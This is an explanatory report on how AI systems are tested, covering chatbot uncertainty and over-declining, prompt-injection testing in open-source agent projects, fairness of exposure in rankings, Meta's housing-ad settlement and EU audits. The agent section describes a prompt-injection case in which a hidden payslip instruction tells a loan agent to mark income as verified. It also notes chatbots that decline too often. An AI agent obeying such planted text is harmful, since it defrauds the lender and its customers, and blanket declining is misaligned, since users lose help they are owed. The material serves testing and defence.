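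Penalties can also reward a chatbot for declining too often. A chatbot that declines every question makes no mistakes and scores zero, which beats the first chatbot's −600 but is useless to a customer. Testers should therefore report right, wrong and declined answers separately, as the table does, and do so for each group of users. If the chatbot declines 20% of questions in standard English and 45% of the same questions in a dialect, dialect speakers get less help even if every answer they receive is right.

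Some questions contain a false assumption. A customer might ask when the bank's student discount ends, although the bank has never had one. A good chatbot corrects the mistake instead of inventing a date. The earlier Anthropic card has about three pages on factual questions and another three on false premises, but they are in a chapter on honesty, so a search for "uncertainty" could easily miss them. These tests are only part of an uncertainty test, because a model can reject every false premise and still be far too sure of its answers to ordinary questions.

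### What agent projects test

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on what it reads. If the bank uses an agent to check applicants' payslips, for example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip to mark the income as verified. To test for this, the bank plants such instructions in a set of payslips, runs the agent, and counts how often it follows them. The bank should also count how often the agent handles honest payslips correctly, because an agent could pass the first test by rejecting every payslip.

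Dai and colleagues looked for tests like this in 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars in May 2026. About two-thirds were coding agents, software engineering agents or personal assistants. As the section on test suites reported, most had conventional tests, but only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. A further label, which about half the projects received, covers evaluations, benchmarks and "red-team-like" checks. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

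These labels overlap. The descriptions of the category with 78 projects and the one with eight both mention adversarial and red-team tests. The researchers use Cordum, which has what they call red-team scenarios for approvals and policies, as an example of the larger category. With a looser definition, the 5.1% would be higher.

A stricter definition might lower the figure. In one of the eight projects, the tests check that a fixed header comes first in every prompt and that the software rejects suspicious file paths. Both are sensible precautions, but checking them doesn't require running a language model and doesn't show whether the model would obey an instruction hidden in an ordinary file.

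The researchers also identified 45 projects in which untrusted text, such as a web page, could influence a later action. They report that 97.8% of these projects, the most exposed to prompt injection, had no test for it, which probably means 44 of the 45. The count of 45 may be too low, because they found 119 projects that let an agent act in a web browser, and almost any web page could contain an attacker's text.

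Many projects have safeguards but no injection tests. Of the 148 projects whose agents can run commands on the user's computer, 137 have an approval or authorisation control and 103 have a sandbox, which limits what the commands can reach. A good sandbox can help even when an injection attack succeeds completely, so a project without injection tests may still have a defence. But the researchers recorded only that these controls exist in the code. They also found that a project may protect one route to an action and leave another open, a gap that an injection test could expose.

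Dai and colleagues' evidence has further limits. They used a language model to help find and summarise material, then checked the candidates by hand, but didn't measure how often independent reviewers would assign the same labels. Their categories include neither fairness nor uncertainty, so the study can't show how many projects test them.

### Tests that leave out the model

In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 377 test functions from 39 frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and 382 from 439 applications built with such toolkits. They recorded which part of the agent each function tested.

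Tools and similar resources, such as databases and code that converts data, accounted for 30% of test functions in frameworks and 39% in applications. The language model accounted for about 5% in both, and prompts for about 1%. By contrast, Openja and colleagues found that 27% of tests in older machine learning projects concerned a model on its own.

Developers have good reasons to leave the model out of their tests, since calling it costs money and its answer can change from one run to the next. In over a fifth of the test functions, they replaced some part of the system with a stand-in, such as one that returns a prepared answer. This lets them quickly check that the payslip agent files an "income verified" message in the right place, but not whether the real model would write that message for a forged payslip.

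Hasan and colleagues worry most about the prompts. In their hypothetical example, a smart-home agent turns on the lights when someone says it's too dark to read. After the model's supplier updates it without notice, the agent sometimes offers to turn on a lamp instead of turning it on. The ordinary tests still pass because no code has changed. An update could cause a fairness or security problem in the same way, by making a bank's chatbot more likely to treat certain names as suspicious or to follow instructions in hidden text.

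A few developers test what the model writes. Four of the 382 test functions in applications (about 1%) used DeepEval, a tool in which a second language model grades the output. One of these tests checks that an agent helping with job applications mentions the right company and no other. None of the sampled framework tests used DeepEval.

The 1% for prompts probably understates how often developers check them. The count included only functions with names beginning "test_", in files named the same way. Many teams keep their evaluations in separate scripts or data files, and Dai and colleagues found evaluation or red-team material in half of the projects they studied.

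The application figures also come mostly from ten of the 439 projects. These ten large projects contain about 70% of all the test functions, and the researchers sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests, so about 270 of the 382 sampled functions came from them. Many small projects can't have contributed any.

Counting tests doesn't reveal whether they would catch a mistake. For *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the existing tests of ten popular agents and looked at the code that handles the model's output. In the payslip agent, this code might search the model's reply for the word "verified" and update the customer's record. If the model writes "cannot be verified", code that checks only for that word would approve the income.

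On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught 34% of them. Kimi Code's tests caught the most, at 71%, and RD-Agent's the fewest, at under 4%. The researchers' test generator found 122 bugs in these agents, 69 of which the developers had confirmed by publication. Some of the untested code clearly matters, although the study doesn't sort the planted faults by property.

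Xiong and colleagues found that the tests generally covered decisions with a few clear outcomes, such as whether a policy allows an action, better than the code that coordinates an agent's work over several steps. The correct result is obvious for a test of a rule that blocks a forbidden website, but not for a test of an attack that unfolds over ten steps. This may partly explain why conventional security tests are common in agents and injection tests are rare.

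### Has security overtaken fairness?

Agent projects probably test security more often than fairness. Three-fifths of the projects that Dai and colleagues reviewed have tests related to security or safety. Hasan and colleagues' list of 35 tested parts includes "security" and "guardrails" but nothing named for fairness. Their list describes parts of the software, so fairness tests could be counted under "output", and Dai and colleagues did not look for fairness tests. Still, the share of these projects that compare results between groups of people is probably well below three-fifths. Most of them write code, browse websites or organise someone's work, so their developers may see no groups to compare.

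The evidence that security testing has displaced bias testing is weaker for the language models themselves. On Reuel and colleagues' scale, scores for bias reporting in release reports fell by a third between 2023 and 2024. One interviewee admitted to playing bias down, and Anthropic tests prompt injection against adaptive attackers. But nobody has scored security reporting on the same scale, so the fall doesn't show that security reporting replaced bias reporting. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 card still includes the bias benchmark BBQ, and outside researchers continue to publish detailed bias evaluations.

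The answer also depends on which tests count as security or fairness. Including tests of a model's hacking ability would put security far ahead in Anthropic's cards, but those tests don't measure resistance to attack. Counting political even-handedness as fairness would narrow the gap between the two. If fairness means that a chatbot serves different groups equally well, testing for it could not have declined much, because the average score for performance disparity was already below 1 in 2022.

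Privacy is far behind both, with an average score of 0.23 for the 47 models released in the first nine months of 2025. Uncertainty has no comparable score.

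## What is tested in recommendation systems?

A recommendation system picks a few items for each person and puts them in order. A job site might choose ten adverts out of 50,000 for each visitor. Nobody knows whether those ten were the best choice, not even the visitor, who didn't see the rest.

A site that ranks adverts can record clicks, but its rankings influence them. People click more on items at the top of a list even when those items aren't relevant, according to *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021). If the site trains on these clicks, an advert that reached the top by luck will look popular and stay there. A bank that uses a model to approve loans has a similar problem, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

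### Replaying old clicks

In an offline replay, a tester hides some of each person's past clicks, runs the system, and checks whether it ranks the hidden items near the top. *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2023) uses three standard metrics. Precision is the share of recommended items that the person chose, and recall is the share of chosen items that the system recommended. The third, nDCG, gives more credit when the system ranks the chosen items higher. If the tester hides one click, a common version of nDCG gives a score of 1 when the system ranks that item first, 0.5 when it is third and 0.29 when it is tenth.

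A replay favours systems that resemble the old one. If a new system recommends a better job that the old system never showed, the person couldn't have clicked on it, so the recommendation counts as a miss. Testers can partly correct for this if the old system included randomness. For example, if it showed an advert to a random 10% of suitable visitors, each click on that advert can count ten times. Weighting clicks this way makes the result noisier, and it can't correct for adverts that nobody saw.

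A replay score also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. *Beyond NDCG* (Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2021) introduced RecList, a free package that applies the idea behind CheckList to recommendations. One of its tests checks for asymmetry, since a shop should suggest a cable to someone buying a television but not a television to someone buying a cable. Another measures how far wrong recommendations are from the right one. Suggesting a thriller to someone who wanted a romantic comedy is worse than suggesting the wrong romantic comedy, but a simple hit rate counts both as failures.

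Chia and colleagues tried RecList on 2,500 test cases from a sportswear shop. Google's recommender and one based on prod2vec had almost the same hit rate in their top ten suggestions (19.9% and 19.7%). But prod2vec did 40% better on rarely viewed products, while Google's did 200% better on the most viewed ones. That difference would matter a lot to a seller of niche products.

None of the tests in this example compares groups of people, attacks the system, or checks privacy or calibration. But RecList lets testers define their own slices of the data, so a shop that knows its customers' ages could compare hit rates by age. *EvalRS* (2022), a later evaluation project with outside participants, used RecList's code.

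### Live tests and outside audits

In an A/B test, a company gives a random half of its visitors the new ranking and compares the two halves. This avoids the main problem with replays, because visitors respond to what the new system shows them.

These tests can still miss harm to small groups. Suppose 5% of a job site's visitors apply for a job, and the site shows a new ranking to 100,000 visitors and the old one to another 100,000. The margin of error on the difference in application rates is about 0.2 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of visitors, it is about 0.6 points, so the new ranking could reduce that group's application rate by a tenth, from 5% to 4.5%, without the test clearly showing it. The result also depends on how the company measures success. If it measures time spent watching videos, a feed that people can't stop watching will score very well.

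Outsiders, who can't run A/B tests on a platform, can set up test accounts that imitate users. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) recommend this for checking social media in *Beyond the Checkbox*. A tester might create two accounts that differ only in their stated age, have them watch the same videos, and compare what the platform shows next. The tester also needs pairs of identical accounts, since these can get different videos too. If identical accounts share 60 of their first 100 videos, and the accounts of a "16-year-old" and a "30-year-old" share 57, age may have made no difference. Solarova and colleagues note that choices such as session length can change the conclusion.

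Alternatively, volunteers can donate records of what a platform showed them. These records reflect real behaviour, but the volunteers may not be typical users, and the tester can't change one thing at a time.

### How a 4% difference in score triples exposure

A recommendation system can be unfair to its users or to the providers whose goods, posts or profiles it recommends. A test of fairness to users might compare hit rates for men and women, or check whether both see the same well-paid jobs. Tests of fairness to providers usually measure exposure, the attention an item gets because of its place in the list. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, set out an early framework for ranking items within limits on exposure.

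Suppose an employer searches a job site for candidates, and the site ranks six people by predicted score. Employers look at the second candidate half as often as the first, the third candidate one-third as often as the first, and so on.

| Place | Group | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 5 | B | 0.78 | 0.20 |
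| 6 | B | 0.77 | 0.17 |

Group A's average score is 0.81 and group B's is 0.78, a difference of about 4%. But average exposure is 0.61 for A and 0.21 for B, so people in A get about three times as much attention. The gap depends on how quickly attention falls with rank. With the gentler discount that nDCG uses, A gets 1.8 times as much.

*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss and Sarvi, 2022) describes the common standard that exposure should be proportional to merit. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) measures this by comparing each group's exposure divided by its relevance. Here A gets 2.9 times as much exposure per point of score. Other definitions ignore merit and compare exposure alone, according to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021). A tester who uses merit should check where the scores came from, because a model trained on the choices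 of biased employers will underrate the people those employers overlooked.

A site can't fix this within one list, because one group has to come first. It could instead rank group A first in 52% of searches and group B first in the other 48%, which would make exposure almost exactly proportional to score. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains that researchers usually measure exposure over many rankings for this reason. But an employer who searches only once sees only one order, and the paper adds that some uses, such as lists of job candidates, may require every list to be fair.

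Some companies have published fairness results. In 2019, LinkedIn engineers described a method that keeps the gender mix among top results in its recruiter search close to the mix among all qualified candidates. In an A/B test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled without hurting business metrics, and LinkedIn adopted the method for all users of the tool. Airbnb reported that in 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their booking attempts and guests perceived as Black in 91.4%. These figures cover the whole marketplace, including hosts who turn guests away, so they aren't a test of the search ranking.

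### Meta's housing adverts

The most detailed public record of fairness testing comes from a June 2022 lawsuit in which the US government accused Meta of discriminating in who saw housing adverts on Facebook. Under the settlement, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty and built a Variance Reduction System to reduce differences by sex and race in who saw these adverts, according to the US Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

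Adverts on Facebook compete in an auction. Meta multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the person will respond, then adds a quality score. If the model predicts that men are more likely than women to click on a housing advert, men will tend to see it more, even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone. The new system raises or lowers bids to counteract this.

To calculate the "variance" used in the settlement, a tester finds the gap between each group's share of an advert's impressions (the times it appears on someone's screen) and the group's share of all adverts shown to the eligible audience, then adds up the gaps and halves the total. If women get 50% of all adverts shown to the eligible audience but 60% of one advert's impressions, the variance by sex is 10%. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

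Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. For adverts with over 1,000 impressions, they were:

| Requirement | Adverts that had to meet it | Adverts that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

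Guidehouse is a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the department's consent. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, but this mostly confirms Meta's arithmetic, because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. It also tested the calculation on artificial data. It could not check how often each group saw the adverts.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's mitigation system by buying adverts. They ran 36 pairs of adverts, labelling one in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. However, they had to estimate the eligible audience from the adverts with the system on, so the low variance of those adverts is partly a result of the method. More convincingly, the share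 of Black viewers for a hair product advert fell from 60–65% without the system to 43–44% with it, close to the average across the adverts with the system on.

The system lowered variance, but on average adverts using it reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair advert, both groups saw the advert less with the system. Reducing everyone's access to equalise it is known as levelling down, and the settlement's metrics do not prevent it.

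Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the metrics. An advert has zero variance by sex if 100 men see it once each and one woman sees it 100 times. Meta could also meet the 81% target for race by leaving out the largest 19% of adverts, which received 79% of all impressions in a sample of political adverts. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, but Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of adverts that passed and failed. Variance by sex and by race could also both be low even if Black women see few of the adverts. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) criticises the system for not covering such combinations.

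Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which it has no agreed targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, 55–60% of its viewers were Black, much closer to the result without the system. That test used only one advert, repeated with three audiences, so it is limited evidence about job and credit adverts in general.

Court supervision was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, all from 2023 and 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025, so the lack of later reports is only weak evidence that the reviews stopped.

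### What auditors check under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create and pay for an independent audit every year. The risks include harm to mental health, children, elections and fundamental rights. Platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

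Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors checked users' control over recommendations in the first round of audits, published in late 2024. YouTube's auditors looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings affected them, but didn't report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors checked that users could easily find and change the options. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether the options had worked throughout the period. They were the most open about the limits of their evidence, and they gave a negative conclusion, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones.

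Platforms' own explanations of their recommendations can also mislead an auditor. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It found that, for systemic risks, auditors largely checked whether a platform had documented its process and linked each risk to a response. Auditors gave no opinion on whether four platforms under investigation by the European Commission had met their duties to assess and reduce these risks. FTI Consulting did criticise X, partly for failing to assess how its recommender system affects the risks. X declined to follow FTI's advice and hired a different auditor, which gave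 no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports from the second round of audits and found no negative opinions on the recommendation rules, compared with 13–25% a year earlier, depending on the rule. Many platforms still didn't explain how much weight each factor gets. KPMG audits platforms itself, including TikTok in the first round, so it has an interest in the audits looking useful. The improvement is good evidence that platforms documented their systems better, but not that their recommendations improved.

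In November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to stop its feed from leading people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. TikTok had named some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission found that it hadn't analysed them properly, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on viewing time. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok calls them "fundamentally inaccurate".

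### Fake ratings, private histories and uncertain rankings

Researchers have studied attacks with fake ratings since the early 2000s. To test a system against these attacks, a tester adds fake accounts to a copy of the data, has them give one product the highest rating, retrains the system, and counts how many more real users see that product in their top ten. The test should include products with few ratings, because they are much easier to promote. If a product has 20 ratings averaging 3 stars, 20 fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4. If it has 2,000 ratings with the same average, the same attack raises it to only 3.02.

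Real platforms face this threat. Solarova and colleagues describe how networks of fake accounts helped TikTok's recommendations promote a once-marginal candidate in Romania's 2024 election. Amazon said it blocked over 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, but that figure counts only the reviews it caught. A company could plant fake reviews to measure what share gets through, but it would have good reasons to keep the result from attackers.

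Recommendations can also reveal what people bought, watched or read. In 2011 Calandrino and colleagues inferred some customers' purchases by tracking changes in public lists of related products. They started with a few purchases they already knew a customer had made, then looked for other items that began to appear beside those products in the lists. An earlier study of film ratings that Netflix had released without names found that eight ratings with approximate dates could single out 99% of the records, even if two of the eight were wrong.

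There is less public evidence that companies run these privacy tests themselves. Meta adds noise to its race estimates to provide differential privacy. Guidehouse examined whether this noise distorted the variance results, but that doesn't test whether the noise protects people's privacy.

Calibration matters most where a probability affects a price or an auction. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 per response for an advert with a 1% chance of getting one, and another bids $1 for an advert with a 1.5% chance. Ignoring quality scores, the first should win because its expected value is 2 cents, against 1.5 cents for the second. If the model wrongly gives the second advert a 3% chance, the second wins. Facebook engineers wrote in 2014 that they measured calibration as the ratio of expected to actual clicks, which is evidence that it is tested in practice.

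Scores can be well calibrated even when the order of a list is unreliable. In the job example, neighbouring candidates' scores differ by 0.01. If retraining the model on a slightly different sample typically moves each score by 0.05, the order is close to arbitrary, yet the first candidate gets six times as much exposure as the last. A tester could retrain the model 20 times and report how often each candidate comes first. Neither Chia and colleagues' results nor the audit findings on recommendation rules that KPMG summarises include a test like this.

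### Do recommendation systems lead on fairness testing?

Openja and colleagues' figure of 6% for fairness tests in recommendation can't support that claim, because it doesn't match their own project data. Meta's housing adverts are better evidence, because they were subject to numerical fairness targets that a court could enforce, with a review every four months. Few other deployed AI systems have had targets like these. But the targets covered only one type of advert in one country, and they exist because the government sued.

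Other advertising platforms seem to do less than Meta, whose system Corpus and Koenecke (2026) describe as an exception in *Into the Unknown*. They worked with a US state agency that used Google adverts to promote help for small businesses and wanted to reach women and men equally. The adverts consistently went more to users whom Google had labelled male. Google lets advertisers target men or women, but not people whose gender it couldn't infer. The researchers and the agency therefore had to correct the imbalance themselves, by splitting the budget to use gender targeting without excluding those people.

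Fairness testing is arguably more advanced in face recognition than in recommendation, since NIST has tested hundreds of face recognition systems from many developers on the same photos and published results by group. No public body does this for recommendation systems. A shared test would be harder to run because each recommender depends on its own users and catalogue, but a regulator could still require large platforms to measure exposure and recommendation quality in the same way and report them by group.

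## Why do teams leave these tests out?

Meta built its fairness test for housing adverts only after the US government sued. Other teams may leave such tests out because nobody requires or rewards them, but there are four other possible explanations:

- There is no agreed method, or no tool that suits the team's system.
- The team has no data on protected groups, such as its users' race or sex.
- Nobody on the team has the training.
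- The team has judged that the property matters little for its system.

Testing any machine learning system is hard. *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft study, surveyed 87 people and interviewed seven senior practitioners at well-known IT companies. Teams had trouble collecting test data, testing components that depend on each other, and preventing models from performing worse after a change. For example, if the bank changes how it cleans income data, every default probability may shift, and a tester may struggle to tell which part of the system caused a failure.

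These problems affect correctness tests too, and teams run those anyway, so the problems alone don't explain why teams test fairness, security, privacy and uncertainty less than correctness.

### 161 studies of industry practice

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. All of them collected evidence from people who work on AI in companies, on topics including fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

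Awareness of fairness has grown. In many studies from before 2023, participants had never tested a system for it, and participants elsewhere who had were often reacting to a public complaint. In later studies, many participants described regular procedures and used toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn. The best evidence of changing attitudes comes from interviews with the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, which pointed to a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

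*Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) drew on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams and a survey of another 267. A larger share of respondents considered fairness important in a 2024 survey than in the 2018 survey, but the samples differed, which may explain part of the increase.

The evidence that fairness testing itself has become common is weaker. One of the later studies Deng and colleagues cite is based on interviews with practitioners who specialise in AI fairness. Their accounts show that some companies now have dedicated procedures, but not how many.

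Three obstacles persisted throughout the period. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported a lack of expertise or training, more than 120 reported weak support from employers, and more than 100 reported tools or guidelines that were too abstract for daily work. These figures count papers, not companies, and don't measure how serious each obstacle was, so they can't establish which one matters most.

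The review has other limits:

- Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers with an average of 27 participants. Only two papers included controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is about what people believe causes the problem. An experiment could give some teams training and others extra time, then see which teams run more fairness tests.
- Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The review gives conflicting figures for the United States, putting its share at about 80% of papers in one place and 38% in another.
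- Most of the studies concern systems that make predictions, like the loan model, and not generative AI.
- All nine reviewers had written studies that met their own criteria, and five of them work at Microsoft. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but an outsider might have been more critical of the methods.

### What teams do instead of a fairness test

de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. They worked on four projects: translating sign language, modelling equipment for the energy industry, using language models in education, and recognising faces.

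Most participants described informal methods of testing for bias. They balanced the training data, created artificial examples of underrepresented people, changed image details such as shirts and hand features, and adjusted the model after each round of feedback. They also checked accuracy, precision and recall. Some used A/B tests to look for bias against particular groups of users.

Many of these methods try to prevent unfairness without measuring whether it remains. Suppose the bank trains its loan model on equal numbers of loans from groups A and B. The model may still refuse a larger share of qualified applicants from B than from A, perhaps because B's income records are less complete. The bank would have to compare the two groups' results to find out. One participant did warn that accuracy can hide a model's real performance on unbalanced data.

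The participants named five obstacles: poor or unrepresentative data, lack of time, lack of suitable tools and metrics, gaps in their team's knowledge, and models whose behaviour they couldn't explain. Several also said they hadn't thoroughly tested how their model would perform under extreme changes in its data, such as very different lighting. This is more a robustness problem than a fairness one, but a camera that fails in poor light may fail more often for people with dark skin.

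Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, cast a wider net. They interviewed 26 people whose projects covered 23 countries, most of them in teams of 4 to 12. They sorted the participants by how they evaluated fairness:

| How they evaluated fairness | Participants |
|---|---|
| Explicit fairness metrics, such as equalized odds | 3 |
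| Ordinary performance metrics, such as accuracy | 11 |
| Limited evaluation or none | 12 |

One participant who used ordinary metrics said that a Covid-19 model is fair if its accuracy is above 80%. A model could be that accurate overall and still be wrong for most patients in a small group.

One of the 12 participants with "limited evaluation or none" did run a reasonable test, essentially a flip test. They gave a chatbot Christian and Muslim versions of the same query and considered it fair if the results were equal. They also described rephrasing queries many times and picking those on which the chatbot reacted least to sensitive attributes. If a team reports results only for queries chosen this way, its chatbot will look fairer than it is.

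Three out of 26 is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 30% even if the participants were a random sample. The two interview studies also share an author, Ronnie de Souza Santos, so they aren't fully independent. Still, their findings suggest that formal fairness testing is not yet routine. The regular procedures in Deng and colleagues' review may exist mostly at large companies with specialist staff.

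### Can we believe what people say in interviews?

People may describe better practices than they follow, especially when the subject is discrimination and their employer's reputation is at stake. For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*, researchers had to assure their contacts that they wouldn't link findings to any person, team or company. Volunteers for a fairness study probably also care more about fairness than their colleagues do.

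Interviewers can reduce this problem. de Souza Santos and colleagues compared what people said with test plans and other internal documents. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of AI developers in Europe, asked participants to name privacy risks before showing them a list. People who see the list first can easily agree that a risk is important even if they had never thought of it.

In Boufaied and colleagues' study, 16 of the 26 participants said they left fairness out when weighing it against performance, usability and deadlines. If people tend to make themselves look good, such admissions are more credible than claims of good practice, so the true share among similar practitioners is probably not much lower.

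The reasons teams give for leaving out these tests are less reliable than their admission that they do, partly because "We had no time" is more comfortable to say than "I didn't think of it". Their answers also seem to depend a lot on how the question is worded. Only one person named lack of time when interviewers asked about challenges in applying fairness, but deadlines came up repeatedly when they asked about trade-offs with other goals.

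### Do teams lack methods and tools?

Teams have plenty of fairness metrics and tools available. One toolkit has over 70 metrics, and researchers have collected 62 free tools for finding or reducing bias. The larger problem is choosing among them. Almost any model will pass at least one metric if a team tries enough of them. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners applied every metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify calling the model fair.

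Existing tools may also be awkward to use. In *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice*, Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues examined 398 open-source projects and surveyed 100 practitioners. Developers mostly relied on simple checks, such as whether the program runs without crashing, and wrote them with general tools like pytest. They rarely used specialised testing tools or metamorphic tests. Survey respondents blamed the effort of adding specialised tools to a project and the tools' poor fit with existing work.

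This is good evidence that inconvenience matters. It better explains why teams leave out tests that are hard to build, such as an adaptive attack or a privacy audit that needs hundreds of trained models, than why they leave out easy ones. A team that badly wanted to compare approval rates between two groups could do so in a few lines of its own code.

The lack of an agreed definition of fairness is a bigger obstacle to testing in some fields than in others. A bank can at least use a definition from lending law, but a team building a chatbot has to decide what counts as a fair answer to an open question. Practitioners in recent studies struggled to do this.

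### Do they lack data on protected groups?

Of the 26 people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, 12 mentioned data problems, the most common challenge in applying fairness. That category includes messy records, unbalanced data and restricted access, so the count doesn't show how many people lacked information about race or sex.

Deng and colleagues report that many companies struggle to recruit users from marginalised communities for testing, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. The data may also belong to another organisation. For example, the vendor that supplies the bank's loan model may want to check it for bias, but only the bank holds the applicants' records.

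Missing labels therefore make it hard to compare results for actual customers, but they don't prevent every fairness test. The participant with the chatbot didn't need to know any user's religion, because the test put the religion in the query.

A team may also have the data for a fairness test and still not run one. An AI engineer in Ecuador told Boufaied and colleagues that a model trained on US data kept making mistakes for Black people. The company had its own team to create and label more data on people with dark skin and on women. But the engineer said, "we don't measure fairness", because the main concern was performance.

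### Do they lack training?

Some teams clearly don't know enough about fairness to test for it. In a study that Deng and colleagues cite, participants tried to make a model fair by removing sex from its inputs, but other inputs can still put one group at a disadvantage, as with college default rates at Earnest. Several studies found that people who wanted to use fairness toolkits didn't understand the difference between metrics such as disparate impact and equal opportunity.

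Lack of training explains bad tests better than it explains missing ones, because some people who know how to test for fairness still don't get to do it. The best-equipped participant in Boufaied and colleagues' study was a data science manager who had used several fairness metrics, calibration by group and Fairlearn. The manager still said that teams would give fairness a low priority unless it was an explicit product requirement.

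Training also partly depends on incentives. A company that doesn't value fairness tests has little reason to pay for courses on them or to hire someone who already knows how to run them.

### Are the incentives too weak?

Of the explanations for missing fairness tests, weak organisational support has the strongest evidence. Deng and colleagues call it perhaps the most salient challenge in their review. People who work on responsible AI often have to follow product teams' schedules, which leave time for only superficial checks. Employers assign engineers to building models first, and managers often resist work that would cost money or delay a launch. Startups find it especially hard to support fairness work because many are struggling to survive.

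In Boufaied and colleagues' interviews, 16 of 26 participants put product features ahead of fairness. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said there was no trade-off to make because "we didn't have a requirement for fairness".

There is some evidence that teams change their practices when their incentives change. Work on explaining AI decisions gained support in some companies once customers asked for it. Some employers made documentation part of their staff's performance targets, which kept people doing it even though it was laborious. Developers of language models have also said that evaluations often depend on sales, business metrics or regulation. None of this evidence comes from experiments, and companies that set documentation targets probably cared more about documentation to begin with.

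Stronger incentives don't necessarily produce good tests. Many practitioners in the reviewed studies feared that checks would become box-ticking, and some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

### When leaving out a test is reasonable

DeepChem, the drug-discovery library, needs no group fairness test because it models molecules. Some participants in the fairness interviews may have been in a similar position. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed people who worked on wireless communication, remote sensing and mapping. One gave the example of a "fairness" requirement that a model predict traffic consistently on all types of road, which is sensible but isn't group fairness. Some of the 16 people who left fairness out of decisions may therefore have had good reason to, but the study doesn't separate them from people like the engineer in Ecuador.

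A team may be right to skip tests for one property and still need tests for another. DeepChem could benefit from calibration tests, for example, because a chemist choosing which of 1,000 molecules to make in the laboratory needs to know whether those rated "90% likely to dissolve" dissolve about 90% of the time. Teams also need to reconsider which tests to leave out when the software's use changes. If someone adapts DeepChem to predict how patients respond to a drug, differences between groups of patients become important.

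Outsiders often can't tell whether a team left out a test deliberately or through neglect. Ten of Boufaied and colleagues' participants reported that their organisations had no official record of fairness requirements. One sentence in the project's documentation would be enough to show that the omission was deliberate, such as "We run no group fairness test because the model's inputs and outputs don't concern people".

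### Security: skills, and the chance of an attack

Early interviews found that organisations had done little to prepare for attacks on their models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes a study of 28 organisations in which most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. It also describes a study of 72 people which found that awareness of security and privacy threats was low because functionality took priority.

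Later evidence suggests that some teams base their defences on how likely they think an attack is. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This fits a considered judgement better than neglect. A small firm whose model sorts its own invoices may reasonably spend less on defences than a bank.

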